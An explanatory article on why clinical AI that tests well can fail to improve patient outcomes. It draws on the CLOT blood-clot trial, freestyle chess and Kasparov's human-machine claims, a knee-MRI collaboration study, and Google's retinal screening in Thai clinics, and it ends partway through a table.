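# Why an accurate clinical AI may not help patients: human factors and the place where it is used

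## The steps between a correct output and a healthier patient

Clinical AI is software that uses a learned model to detect, predict, diagnose or advise in the care of patients. A hospital may run a model on its electronic records to estimate each patient's risk of a complication, a clinic may use one to look for disease in an image, and a doctor may ask one for a second opinion. Developers usually test this software by comparing its outputs with the right answers, and much of it does well. Patients benefit only if other steps also happen, and people do most of them. Someone has to collect the input, notice the output, judge it and act on it. Human factors is the study of how people's abilities, workload and tools interact, and the design of work to fit them.

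Clinical AI that performs well in validation can still show no benefit in a randomised trial. In these trials, researchers assign patients or clinicians by chance to have a tool or go without it, so that the groups should differ in little else. Marwaha and Kvedar (2022), in *Crossing the chasm from model performance to clinical impact*, discussed a review of 65 randomised trials of clinical AI, nearly 40% of which showed no benefit over standard care. Most of the tools had performed well beforehand, with a median c-statistic of 0.83 in validation. The c-statistic is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who has the condition than to a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Those tools are old now and better ones may fail less often, but many of the reasons for failure have little to do with the model. The former world chess champion Garry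 Kasparov has made a similar point about people playing alongside chess computers, that a good process for combining the two can matter more than the strength of either. The process includes who does what, in what order, with which output, and whose judgement decides.

### What the accuracy figures measure

Counts from a real hospital make the terms easier to follow. Walker, French and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Guided Decision-Making for Thromboprophylaxis and Hospital-Acquired Thromboembolic Events Among Hospitalized Children*, ran a trial called CLOT at a children's hospital in Nashville. Their model estimated each child's chance of developing a blood clot in hospital and updated the estimate every day. It flagged a stay once the chance reached 2.5%. In the control group, where doctors never learned of the flags, the results came out like this:

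| | Clot | No clot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 882 | 932 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 7,770 | 7,778 |
| Total | 58 | 8,652 | 8,710 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags, here 50 of 58, or 86%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test clears, here 7,770 of 8,652, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 50 of 932, or about 5%. A reader could get a very different impression of the model from each of these correct figures, because it caught most of the clots but about 19 in 20 of its flags were for children who never had one.

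The positive predictive value was only 5% mostly because clots were rare, occurring in fewer than one in a hundred stays. If one child in ten developed a clot, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 48%. Whether 5% is tolerable depends on the consequences of a false alarm and of a missed clot, and therefore on where the hospital sets the threshold.

Walker and colleagues took these figures from the control group alone. In the other group, a flag might have led a doctor to give a drug that prevented the clot, and the correct flag would then have looked false. A hospital can avoid the same problem with a silent trial, which runs a model on live local data without showing clinicians its output.

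Every such table also needs a reference standard, the evidence used to decide who has the condition. In CLOT it was a scan, but often it is less definitive. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia on 100 chest X-rays and all agreed on only 52.

The sensitivity and specificity of a clinical AI model vary too much to be treated as fixed. Van Calster and colleagues give three reasons why a model's performance varies: patients differ between places, measurements differ, and both change over time. Textbooks tend to present sensitivity and specificity as fixed properties of a test. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, for instance, treats them as stable for practical purposes and leaves the exceptions as an advanced topic.

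In a study of models for diagnosing ovarian cancer, 26% of patients at specialist oncology centres had a malignant tumour, against 10% at other centres, and every model separated malignant from benign tumours better at the oncology centres. A model for detecting hip fractures on X-rays had a c-statistic of 0.78. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were matched for age, weight and similar traits, the figure fell to 0.67. When they also matched for factors such as the make of scanner and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. Much of the model's apparent skill seems to have come from how that health system handled its patients, so there is little reason to expect the same performance at another hospital.

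A model's calibration, the match between its estimated risks and actual rates, can worsen over time even while it ranks patients about as well as before. EuroSCORE predicts death after heart surgery. At the start of a British and Irish data series covering 2001 to 2011, its average estimated risk was 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, its average estimate was 7.6%, nearly three times the actual death rate of 2.8%. Its c-statistic, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, showed no steady decline. By 2011, a surgeon who refused to operate above a fixed estimated risk would have been turning away many patients whose actual risk was below that limit.

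An accuracy figure therefore belongs to a model at a certain hospital, with certain equipment, in a certain year.

### From the output to the patient

Suppose that the figure is good and local. Ferrante di Ruffano, Hyde and colleagues (2012), in *Assessing the value of diagnostic tests*, traced how a test result turns into a change in health, and their account carries over to clinical AI with little adjustment. For a patient to benefit:

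1. the service reaches the patient;
2. staff obtain an input that the model can use;
3. the output is right;
4. someone sees it in time;
5. that person believes it;
6. that person acts on it;
7. the patient can follow through, by attending an appointment or taking a drug;
8. the treatment works.

Even before AI, medicine had often seen correct results fail to help patients. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues describe a trial of a rapid genetic test on nasal swabs that could help to tell viral from bacterial chest infections. Treatment started no sooner, because doctors would not rely on the rapid test alone and waited for the slower bacterial results. In another trial, doctors used the results of a rapid antibiotic-susceptibility test for patients on ventilators who had pneumonia. The results came 2.8 days earlier on average, and the patients had fewer days of fever and on the ventilator.

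Software can also depend on data that is not yet available when it is needed. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, point out that developers often let a model use a laboratory result from the time a nurse took the sample, although the ward gets the result only when the laboratory reports it. Such a model looks accurate on old records but cannot run at the bedside. At the last step, even a test with 99% accuracy may do nothing for patients if no effective treatment exists, as *Defining the clinical pathway in cochrane diagnostic test accuracy reviews* notes.

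An example with invented figures shows how the losses add up. Of 200 people with a treatable disease, a service reaches 80%, and 80% of those reached give a usable input. The model detects the disease in 90% of these people. Clinicians see, believe and act on 60% of the detections. Half of those patients attend for treatment, and it helps half of those who attend, so about 17 of the 200 benefit.

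| Patients remaining | As described | Detection raised to 99% | Action raised to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Reached | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Usable input | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| Detected | 115 | 127 | 115 |
| Acted on | 69 | 76 | 104 |
| Attended | 35 | 38 | 52 |
| Benefited | 17 | 19 | 26 |

A model with 90% sensitivity helps about 17 people in 200. Making the model nearly perfect helps two more, while getting clinicians to act on 90% of its detections helps nine more.

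This pattern arises because the number of patients who benefit is the number who are ill multiplied by the share who get through each step. Raising one share from *p* to *q* therefore multiplies the result by *q*/*p*. Going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by 1.1, and going from 60% to 90% multiplies it by 1.5. Improving a step can multiply the result by at most 1/*p*, which is close to 1 when *p* is already high. This calculation leaves out how hard or expensive each improvement is, and changing what busy staff do may well be harder than buying a better model.

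The arithmetic also assumes that a change at one step does not affect the shares at the others, but in practice the steps are often linked. The people a clinic struggles to reach may also be the ones who cannot get to a follow-up appointment. The extra cases that a more sensitive model finds may be mild ones, for which treatment does less. A model tuned to miss almost nothing will probably raise more false alarms, and staff may then act on a smaller share of its output. The example also leaves out healthy people and any harm that false alarms do to them.

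CLOT shows how few of the patients a model flags may end up being treated. In the group where the hospital used the model, it flagged 974 stays. Blood specialists reviewed 490 of them, because they did no reviews at weekends or on holidays. They judged 203 unsuitable for a preventive blood thinner, for instance because the child was about to have major surgery, and recommended the drug for the other 287. The children's own doctors started it in 74 of those 287. Their reasons for not starting it included imminent discharge, and several teams feared bleeding, although none of the 74 who received the drug had a major bleed.

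Clots occurred in 77 of 8,717 stays with the model and 58 of 8,710 without it, a difference that chance could explain. Walker and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to low uptake of their recommendations, but say the standard dose may also have been too weak. A rough calculation supports the uptake explanation. Flagged children in the control group had clots at a rate of 5.4%, and at that rate 74 untreated children would have had about four. Preventing all of them would have barely changed the total.

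In a commentary for The Hospitalist, the physician F. Perry Wilson examined the 77 stays in which a child developed a clot despite the model. The model had flagged 71 of them. Specialists recommended treatment in 16, and doctors gave it in seven. These counts show where warnings failed to lead to treatment, but they leave out any child whom the drug protected, because that child had no clot.

### The clinic as a work system

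Researchers who study the quality of care describe these problems with three standard terms, structure, process and outcome, which come from the physician Avedis Donabedian's 1966 paper *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (reprinted in 2005). Structure is the setting of care, including equipment, staff and their qualifications, organisation and money. Process is the care itself, such as the tests doctors order and the treatments they give, so a process measure records what clinicians did. Outcome is what happens to the patient, including recovery, restored function and survival.

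Donabedian saw weaknesses in all three measures. Good facilities do not reliably lead to good care. Process measures are quick to collect, but they show only whether clinicians did what current opinion holds to be right. He regarded outcomes as the final test, but warned that they may take years to appear, that much besides medical care affects them, and that a bad outcome does not show which part of the care went wrong. He also thought means and ends were hard to separate, and preferred to picture an "unbroken chain" in which each result is the means to the next.

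In CLOT, doctors gave preventive blood thinners in 2.7% of stays with the model and 1.8% without, a clear increase, but clots did not fall. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) applications for use in cancer pathways* reports a similar result. One research team used an AI tool to prompt doctors to talk with seriously ill cancer patients about their wishes, and took the number of conversations as a sign of better care near the end of life. The tool had no effect on hospice enrolment, length of hospital stay, intensive care at the end of life or deaths in hospital. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji draws the same lesson from decades of hospital quality programmes, that a process measure can improve without better outcomes for patients. A later trial in Kenya found the same with a language model.

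Much of what a tool can do depends on structure. NHS England's *SEIPS quick reference guide and work system explorer* (2022) uses SEIPS, a framework from human-factors engineering, to describe a clinic or hospital as a work system with six elements: people, tasks, tools and technology, the internal environment, the organisation and the external environment. The guide puts people at the centre, on the principle that design should support them rather than compensate for them, and it directs investigators to examine how the elements interact before looking for one person's mistake. In CLOT the tool was sound, but the specialists responsible for reviewing its flags did not do so at weekends, the hospital had no general protocol for preventing clots, and the prescribing doctors were worried about bleeding. Another hospital with the same model, a seven-day rota and an agreed protocol might have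 got a different result. The deployment environment of a clinical AI is the equipment, staffing, time, connectivity, records, referral routes and rules of the place where people use it.

### Whom to compare with whom

Since staff use a tool for some patients and not for others, the choice of comparison can change the answer. An intention-to-treat analysis compares groups as the trial assigned them, whether or not anyone used the tool. The 484 flagged stays that nobody reviewed still count in CLOT's model group, as they should, because a hospital that adopts a weekday service gets a weekday service. (Walker and colleagues made one adjustment, leaving out children who were already on a blood thinner on their first day.)

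An as-used comparison instead covers the patients for whom staff followed the tool. In CLOT, doctors followed the recommendation in 74 stays, and seven of these (9.5%) ended in a clot, against 5.4% of flagged stays in the control group. The rate was probably higher because doctors gave the preventive drug to the children who were in most danger, rather than because the drug raised their risk. The model's own estimates were also higher for these children, and once Walker and colleagues adjusted for those estimates, chance could explain any remaining difference. The same bias can make a tool look better than it is if keen clinicians or healthier patients are the ones who use it. When few people use a tool, though, an intention-to-treat analysis can hide a real benefit to those few.

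Trials also differ in what they assign to have the tool or not. CLOT assigned single hospital stays, so the same doctors looked after children in both groups. This evens out differences between doctors, but a doctor who has had several calls about clots may start to watch for them in every child. A cluster-randomised trial limits this spillover by assigning whole clinics or clinicians, but it usually needs more patients to reach a firm answer.

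### Inaccurate here, or accurate and no help

People often confuse two reasons a deployment can disappoint. The model may be inaccurate in the new place, as the hip-fracture model probably would be at a hospital with different scanners, or it may be accurate there and still not help, as in CLOT. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, lists ways a model that has passed outside testing can still be ineffective: its predictions come too late, repeat what clinicians already know, set off too many alerts or do not fit how people work.

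These problems need different remedies. An inaccurate model needs local testing, then recalibration or retraining. Retraining would have done almost nothing for CLOT. The model missed only six of the 77 stays that ended in a clot, and even if it had caught them all, no one would have been there to review its flags on a Saturday.

A trial that measures only the final outcome cannot show whether a test failed or clinicians did not act on its results. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues give the example of PET scans before lung-cancer surgery. The scans correctly identified patients whose cancer had spread too far for an operation to help, yet just as many patients had their chests opened as without the scans. Because the trial's researchers had recorded the surgeons' decisions, they could see that the scans had worked and that the surgeons preferred to confirm the findings by their usual methods.

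The two failures can also make each other worse. Staff who have seen a model go wrong on their own ward have reason to doubt it when it is right. A successful model can also look inaccurate because, as Van Calster and colleagues observe, it appears to have overestimated the risk when doctors act on its prediction and prevent the event.

Far more research goes into accuracy than into benefit. *Artificial intelligence and computational prediction models for risk stratification, treatment response*, a 2026 review of colorectal cancer, examined 17 clinical tasks for which researchers have built models. For 16 of them, it found no prospective evidence on what happens when a model guides care. For the other, it found one non-randomised study, which used the model as part of a larger package of care around surgery and so could not isolate the model's effect.

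## Freestyle chess in 2005 and Kasparov's argument

*The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010) describes a match Kasparov played in León, Spain, in 1998, a year after he lost to IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. He and his opponent, the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov, each used a computer running a chess program. They drew 3–3, though Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers a month earlier. The programs caught both players' tactical mistakes, so Kasparov's skill at calculation no longer gave him an edge.

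### Two amateurs with three computers

In 2005 Playchess, a server run by the German company ChessBase, held a "freestyle" tournament with almost no limits on help. Entrants could play alone or in teams and use computers, books, databases, friends or grandmasters. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that 48 entrants from 20 countries played in the qualifying stage. The best eleven joined titled players and leading computer teams in a main tournament of 43. Eight went on to a knockout of four-game matches, with $10,000 for the winner. In the main tournament and the knockout, each side had 60 minutes per game plus 15 seconds per move.

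The favourite was Hydra, a chess supercomputer built by the Abu Dhabi group that sponsored the event. A 16-processor Hydra playing without human help scored 3.5 out of 8 in the main tournament and finished 24th. A 32-processor Hydra with some human help scored 4 and finished 16th, although its team had installed a new version two days earlier and had not fully tested it. An unknown entrant called ZackS won the qualifier with 6 out of 7 and the main tournament with 6.5 out of 8, a point ahead of the field both times.

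Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players with computers. Before the semi-finals, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) concluded that a grandmaster with a computer was the strongest chess player on the planet. Most people assumed that the team ZackS had a grandmaster too, and there was a rumour that it was Kasparov. ZackS turned out to be Steven Cramton, a school sports coach, and Zackary Stephen, a database administrator, both from New Hampshire. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported that they won the final 2.5–1.5 against the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and a colleague rated above 2600. Cramton's rating was 1685 and Stephen's was just under 1400, about 1,000 points below some of the grandmasters in the event. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 1,000 points below an opponent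 can expect to score about 0.3 points in 100 games.

The pair used three ordinary computers and mostly two engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. An engine is a program that searches ahead through possible moves and scores the positions it reaches. Their own account of how they chose a move appears in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005):

1. They picked candidate moves, usually three or fewer, from their experience of similar positions or from the moves on which the engines agreed.
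2. They divided the lines between them, and each investigated a few.
3. When either of them found a strong continuation, they looked at it together and compared the engines' verdicts on it.

They also knew the engines well. Stephen had played more than 10,000 engine games on the server, and the two had learned how each program judged different kinds of position. They tried in particular to see past the "horizon effect", in which an engine misses whatever lies just beyond the depth where it stops searching.

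Their third game against Dobrov, the only one in the final that wasn't drawn, shows how they worked. Stephen had tested the opening in hundreds of engine games and found a rare sixteenth move in a recent correspondence game. When they played it, they had about 62 minutes on the clock, two more than at the start, and Dobrov had about 54. At move 23 nearly every engine ranked a pawn move first, but they moved the queen because they thought this would force Dobrov to misplace his own. The method worked less well in very complicated positions, where they ran short of time. In one quarter-final game they made a bad choice and soon thought they were probably lost.

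### The two claims

Kasparov drew two conclusions from the tournament. They are easiest to see as inequalities, where ">" means "plays better chess than":

1. Weak human + machine + better process > strong machine
2. Weak human + machine + better process > strong human + machine + inferior process

The first comparison is between a team like ZackS and a machine like Hydra. The team's computers are weaker, so the people and their process have to make up the difference. Process means everything people do to direct an engine, such as choosing which lines it searches and for how long, and deciding whether to accept its evaluation. A machine playing alone has neither the people nor the process, so this comparison cannot separate their contributions.

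In the second claim, both sides have people and engines, and "process" means how the people and engines share the work. Kasparov found this result more remarkable than the first because the grandmasters understood chess far better than the winners, and some entrants had more computing power.

Kasparov attributed the win to the amateurs' skill at "coaching" their computers to look deeply into positions, but did not say what the grandmasters did worse. That would have been hard to find out, because most of the other quarter-finalists told ChessBase little about their methods. The second claim could easily become circular, because if the better process is defined as whichever one wins, no result could count against it. Testing the claim requires specifying the processes in advance and trying the same ones with weaker and stronger people.

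### How much one tournament can show

ZackS scored 12.5 points from 15 games before the knockout began, so luck on a single day does not explain its win. But this was one team in one event, and a single game decided the final.

The word "weak" is also doubtful. A chess rating measures how well someone plays without help, and this tournament tested how well people played with engines. After 10,000 engine games, Stephen may have been one of the most skilled people there at this. If so, the result shows that knowing a subject and knowing how to use a machine for it are different skills, and is weaker evidence that a good process can make up for a lack of skill. I expect that skill and process both played a part. Anyone can copy the habit of splitting up the lines and comparing engines, but learning to recognize when Fritz is wrong takes a lot of practice.

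Later tournaments in the series gave mixed results. A team running Hydra won the next one, according to ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*. ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reported that a 32-processor machine playing on its own had come first in the main stage of the sixth tournament, but it finished sixth in the final. Nickel (2007), in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, names the winners as Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the engine Rybka, and his wife Iweta, an international master. ChessBase noted that none of the earlier champions reached the final of the eighth and last event in 2008. A forum history by Ozymandias (2019), a follower of the game, sides with Kasparov, arguing that the series ended the supposed supremacy of grandmasters with good hardware.

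*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* makes a larger comparison that depends less on who won. It updates data on the quality of freestyle games that the chess researcher Kenneth Regan gathered for *Average is Over*, a book by the economist Tyler Cowen. It uses a later engine, Stockfish 4, to judge 850 freestyle performances and about as many by computers alone from 2005 to 2008. Freestyle teams had 85 of the 100 best performances as measured by how often they chose Stockfish's top-ranked move, but they did slightly worse than the computers on average error per move. Many of the best computer performances came from matches with more time per game, which may partly explain the computers' better result on error.

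### What happened as engines improved

By 2013 Cowen thought that people might soon have nothing to add. Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), a post on Cowen's blog, lists four ways in which a person can improve on an engine:

- steering its search away from pointless lines;
- noticing where engines disagree and making them look deeper there;
- deciding when to spend more or less time on a move;
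- preparing an opening trap for the opponent's program.

All but the second become harder to exploit as engines improve. Disagreements between engines remain useful, but they take longer to find, and it gets harder to judge which engine to trust once none has an obvious weakness. Cramton and Stephen had relied heavily on knowing the engines' weaknesses.

The value of human help also depended on the time available. Around 2008 the best teams still beat engines alone at 90 minutes a game. By 2013 some players thought this was no longer true, though people still helped when they had a day for each move. Cowen expected a similar decline for people who help a computer read medical scans. They might add real value for years, then less and less, then none.

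Correspondence chess gives people the most time to think, and its international federation allows engines. Jon Edwards won the 32nd world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from an opponent's clerical error. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, blames neural-network engines for making wins very rare within about two years. Tani's (2025) *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* records 126 draws and ten wins in the next final, with the wins occurring only because a former champion, A. S. Dronov, died during the event. Ten players shared the title. The 34th final began in December 2024, and Tani's (2026) *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* records that when 54% of its games were finished, all of them had been draws.

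People still disagree about what these draws mean. The writer gwern argues that the era of "centaurs", or teams of humans and engines, lasted barely a decade in chess and would have been shorter if serious research on computer chess had continued. In the board game Go, gwern says, it lasted a year at best. Edwards thinks people can still make long plans that engines miss. In one game of the 32nd final, Edwards spent 37 moves inducing an opponent to advance a pawn to a certain square. The next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which the rules do not allow, so the game was a draw.

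The draws could mean that people add nothing, or that they add a little but both sides already play too well for it to change a result. A fair test would enter an unattended engine on the same hardware, and the championship finals offer no such comparison. In principle a team can always match its engine by playing every move it suggests, so it falls behind only when the person wrongly overrules the engine or wastes time. People have probably stopped helping at ordinary speeds, and in correspondence chess any help they give no longer shows in the scores. Kasparov's first claim was plausible for the engines of 2005 but is much weaker for today's.

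### A test on knee scans

Cabitza, Campagner and Sconfienza (2021) tested both claims on a medical task in *Studying human-AI collaboration protocols*. Twelve radiologists in Italy each judged whether the same 427 knee MRI scans showed a lesion, such as a torn ligament, and rated their confidence and the difficulty of each case. The researchers excluded the most and least accurate radiologists as outliers. The remaining ten had an average accuracy of 80.77%.

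They trained two models on 702 other scans. The weaker model was right on 81.72% of the test scans and the stronger on 84.54%. The stronger model beat all ten remaining radiologists, the best of whom scored 84.07%. However, one of the two radiologists excluded as outliers had scored 86.18%.

Each simulated team had a radiologist as first reader, the weaker model as second and another radiologist as third. Ten radiologists make 90 such ordered pairs. The researchers ran every team through eight protocols and compared the average results with the stronger model alone:

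| Protocol | Who decides | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model alone | The model | 84.54% | 94.76% | 76.27% |
| Simple majority | The first two readers if they agree; otherwise a third settles it | 87.66% | 82.96% | 91.47% |
| Accuracy-weighted majority | As above, with votes weighted by each reader's accuracy | 87.66% | 82.96% | 91.47% |
| Confidence-weighted majority | As above, with votes weighted by confidence | 87.75% | 82.97% | 91.62% |
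| Cautious | The more confident of two readers, if the gap is large and the case fairly easy; otherwise a majority of three | 85.99% | 79.88% | 90.93% |
| Specificity-oriented | The first reader if the verdict is "normal"; otherwise a second reads, and a third settles any disagreement | 85.05% | 76.08% | 92.32% |
| Sensitivity-oriented | The first reader if the verdict is "abnormal"; otherwise a second reads, and a third settles any disagreement | 83.38% | 84.47% | 82.50% |
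| Presumptuous | The more confident of two readers; a third joins only if their confidence is equal | 82.37% | 75.97% | 87.54% |
| OR rule | Either of two readers can call the scan abnormal | 81.29% | 95.18% | 70.04% |

With the same people and the same weaker model, five protocols were more accurate than the stronger model and three were less accurate. This supports Kasparov's first claim and also shows that a poor process can do worse than the stronger model.

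Whether the majority vote was better depends on which mistakes matter. It would miss about 170 of every 1,000 knees with a lesion, compared with about 52 for the stronger model, but it would raise about 85 false alarms per 1,000 healthy knees, compared with about 237 for the model. All of its gain in accuracy came from fewer false alarms. Only the OR rule matched the model's sensitivity, and it raised even more false alarms than the model. A different threshold would have changed the model's balance of misses and false alarms, so a comparison at one threshold may make the vote look better than it is.

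For the second claim, the researchers formed teams from the five least accurate radiologists, who averaged 79.20%, and from the five most accurate, who averaged 82.34%. Both groups used the weaker model. With a majority vote, the weak teams reached 87.03%. The strong teams did worse under four other protocols: 85.27% with the specificity-oriented one, 85.22% with the sensitivity-oriented one, 83.79% with the presumptuous one and 82.67% with the OR rule. With a majority vote, the strong teams reached 88.15%. More accurate radiologists still helped, but majority voting cut their lead from about three percentage points to about one.

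These differences are less certain than the study's very small p-values suggest. The 90 teams share ten radiologists, so their results are far from independent. The majority vote also beat the stronger model by only about 13 scans out of 427.

### Why voting helps

Suppose that three readers are each right with probability *p*, and that their errors are independent. A majority is right if all three are right, which has probability *p*³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). Together these give

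3*p*² − 2*p*³

For *p* = 0.81, close to the average of the readers in the study, the result is about 0.905. Three readers who are each wrong on 19% of scans would be wrong on fewer than 10% as a group. (The group is wrong whenever at least two readers are wrong, so its error rate is higher than the cube of one reader's error rate, which Cabitza and colleagues give as a rough estimate. The cube is the chance that all three are wrong.) Voting helps only when *p* is above one half. Three readers who are each right 40% of the time would be right about 35% of the time as a group.

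The real vote reached 87.66%, so about 30% of the expected gain was missing, probably because readers tend to make mistakes on the same scans. If they always erred on exactly the same scans, voting would gain nothing. If instead 10% of scans misled every reader, and each reader were independently right on 90% of the rest, each would still be right on 81% of all scans, but the majority would be right on only about 87.5%, close to what the study found.

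Cabitza and colleagues deliberately had each radiologist fill in an online questionnaire separately, without seeing the model's advice, and combined the answers afterwards. This was partly to avoid automation bias, which is following a machine's advice when it is wrong. How a hospital arranges the work matters because a radiologist who sees the model's verdict first may repeat its errors, and then the two votes are worth less than two independent ones. The radiologist might also learn something from the model, which a simulated vote cannot show.

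Independent reading also takes time. Going by the study's efficiency figures, a majority vote needed about 2.3 readings per scan, and radiologists did about 1.3 of them. The study did not measure whether a busy department could sustain this workload, or whether any patient would have done better.

### Where medicine differs from chess

Medical journals have published comparisons with chess, including a 2026 essay in JAMA, and researchers have begun to compare the performance of doctors who use AI to that of AI alone. Clinical work differs from chess in ways that could make people either more useful or less useful.

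Kasparov called chess a "100 percent information game" because both players can see everything on the board. A clinical model has only the information someone has entered. A doctor can ask another question, examine the patient or notice that the patient has stopped taking a drug listed in the record. People may therefore still contribute useful information even when a model draws better conclusions than they do from the same facts.

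Chess also has fixed rules and an agreed definition of winning, but doctors can disagree about a diagnosis, and patients can reasonably differ over whether a longer life is worth a treatment's side effects. A process that is better for one goal may be worse for another, as happened in the knee study even though the choice was only between normal and abnormal.

Learning when to overrule a machine is also harder in medicine. Stephen could play thousands of engine games and see the result of each one. A doctor who rejects a model's advice may not learn for years whether that was right, and may never learn if the patient moves away. Even when the outcome is known, it is weak evidence about a single decision, because many other things affect the outcome.

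A chess move takes effect as soon as a player makes it, whereas a treatment also depends on the patient agreeing to it and following through.

Finally, Cramton and Stephen used three computers and gave one game their full attention for an hour or more. A doctor in a clinic may have several patients waiting, notes to write and test results to check, and comparing a model's advice with other evidence leaves less time for all of these.

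## Screening for diabetic eye disease in Thai clinics

A model cannot help a patient until staff can give it a usable input. Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease had trouble at this step when nurses in Thailand began using it in late 2018. The case is old, but researchers observed how clinics worked with the software as well as measuring its accuracy, which few had done before.

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In this condition, diabetic retinopathy, the vessels leak or become blocked. In the most advanced stage, proliferative retinopathy, fragile new vessels grow and may bleed. Fluid can also collect at the centre of the retina (macular oedema) at any stage. People may notice nothing until they start to lose their sight, and treatment works best before then, so many health services photograph the retinas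 of people with diabetes every year or two. A grader looks at the photographs and usually refers patients with moderate or worse retinopathy ("referable" retinopathy) to an eye doctor.

### The old route

*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) reports that Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 1,500 ophthalmologists, including 200 retinal specialists. Half of these doctors worked in Bangkok, while most patients lived 100 km or more from the provincial hospitals where ophthalmologists usually practise. The health ministry set up a national screening programme in 2013 and aimed to screen at least 60% of people with diabetes in each region. It reached fewer than half of them each year, partly because it had too few trained graders. The programme is free. It takes one photograph of each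 eye, without drops to widen the pupil, according to *Longitudinal Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in a Nationwide Screening Program*.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, describe how the clinics handled eye photographs before the AI arrived. A nurse took the photograph and made a first assessment. If it looked normal, the nurse emailed it to an ophthalmologist in a batch that might hold several weeks' worth of images, and the results typically came back one to two weeks later. Some nurses sent abnormal-looking images by instant message instead and usually had an answer within days. The process could take up to ten weeks, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Most nurses felt able to recognise retinopathy but could not tell how severe it was, so they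 depended on the ophthalmologist to decide who needed an appointment.

A model that gave a specialist's answer in ten minutes seemed well suited to this problem. Google had built one by 2016, and its sister company Verily obtained a European CE mark for it in 2018 under the name ARDA, according to Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked*.

### Accuracy on stored photographs

Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues tested the model on existing photographs of 7,517 patients from the Thai screening programme. They compared it with 13 graders from the programme, one from each health region. A panel of retinal specialists supplied the reference standard. On 25,326 images, the model had a sensitivity of 97% for referable retinopathy, compared with 74% for the graders. Its specificity was 96%, compared with 98% for the graders. Of the 398 images that showed proliferative disease, the graders would have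 failed to refer 56 and the model would have failed to refer 18.

These figures somewhat overstate the accuracy of both the model and the graders. The panel mainly reviewed images on which the model and the grader disagreed, and the researchers generally assumed that the answer was correct when the two agreed. When the panel checked a 5% sample of the agreed images, it found some shared mistakes. Extrapolating from that sample lowered the estimated sensitivity to 86% for the model and 61% for the graders.

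The figures also leave out 4,595 of 29,943 images, about 15%, because the grader, the model or both had marked them as ungradable, meaning too poor to read. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's performance. In a clinic, the nurse still has to care for a patient whose image is ungradable.

### Eight months in eleven clinics

Google's researchers regularly visited 11 clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai over eight months, watching nurses screen patients and interviewing them. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains that this work ran alongside a prospective study of the model's accuracy, so the patients were research participants under medical supervision.

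Lighting differed from clinic to clinic. Pupils narrow in bright light, so when staff don't use eye drops, photographs taken in a bright room tend to be darker and show less of the retina. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor conditions. The system was trained on high-quality scans, and its designers had set it to give no result for images below a certain quality. It rejected more than a fifth of the nurses' images.

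The system also had to upload each photograph to a remote server, and several clinics had slow connections. MIT Technology Review quotes a nurse whose clinic screened only ten patients in the first two hours, although people had been waiting since 6 a.m. Staff sometimes had to reschedule appointments.

Nurses tried to work around the rejections by retaking or editing the photographs, which held up the queue further. They were particularly frustrated when the system rejected an image in which they could see no sign of disease. Under the original study protocol, a patient whose image was rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which could mean losing a day's pay and finding transport. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that worries about time, cost and travel led some nurses to discourage patients from joining the study. The accuracy figures and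 the rejection rate do not include patients who stayed away for this reason.

Nurses did see benefits. They could refer a patient immediately after a positive result, and one nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own became much faster. Some hoped to learn from the system's answers, or to use them as support when doctors dismissed their readings ("They don't believe us," one told Beede and colleagues).

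### How a quality threshold moves the cost

A quality threshold protects patients from a confident answer based on an unreadable image. A stricter threshold also protects the model's measured accuracy by removing the hardest images from the calculation. To see how much the excluded images can matter, suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 120 have referable retinopathy, a proportion close to that among the images in the 2019 study. The model has 97% sensitivity and 96% specificity on the people whose images it accepts, and it rejects the images of 21% of people with the disease and 21% of those without it.

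| | Rejected people left out of the count | Rejected people all referred | Rejected people sent home |
|---|---|---|---|
| People referred | 120 | 330 | 120 |
| Referred people who have the disease | 92 | 117 | 92 |
| Sensitivity | 97% | 98% | 77% |
| Specificity | 96% | 76% | 97% |

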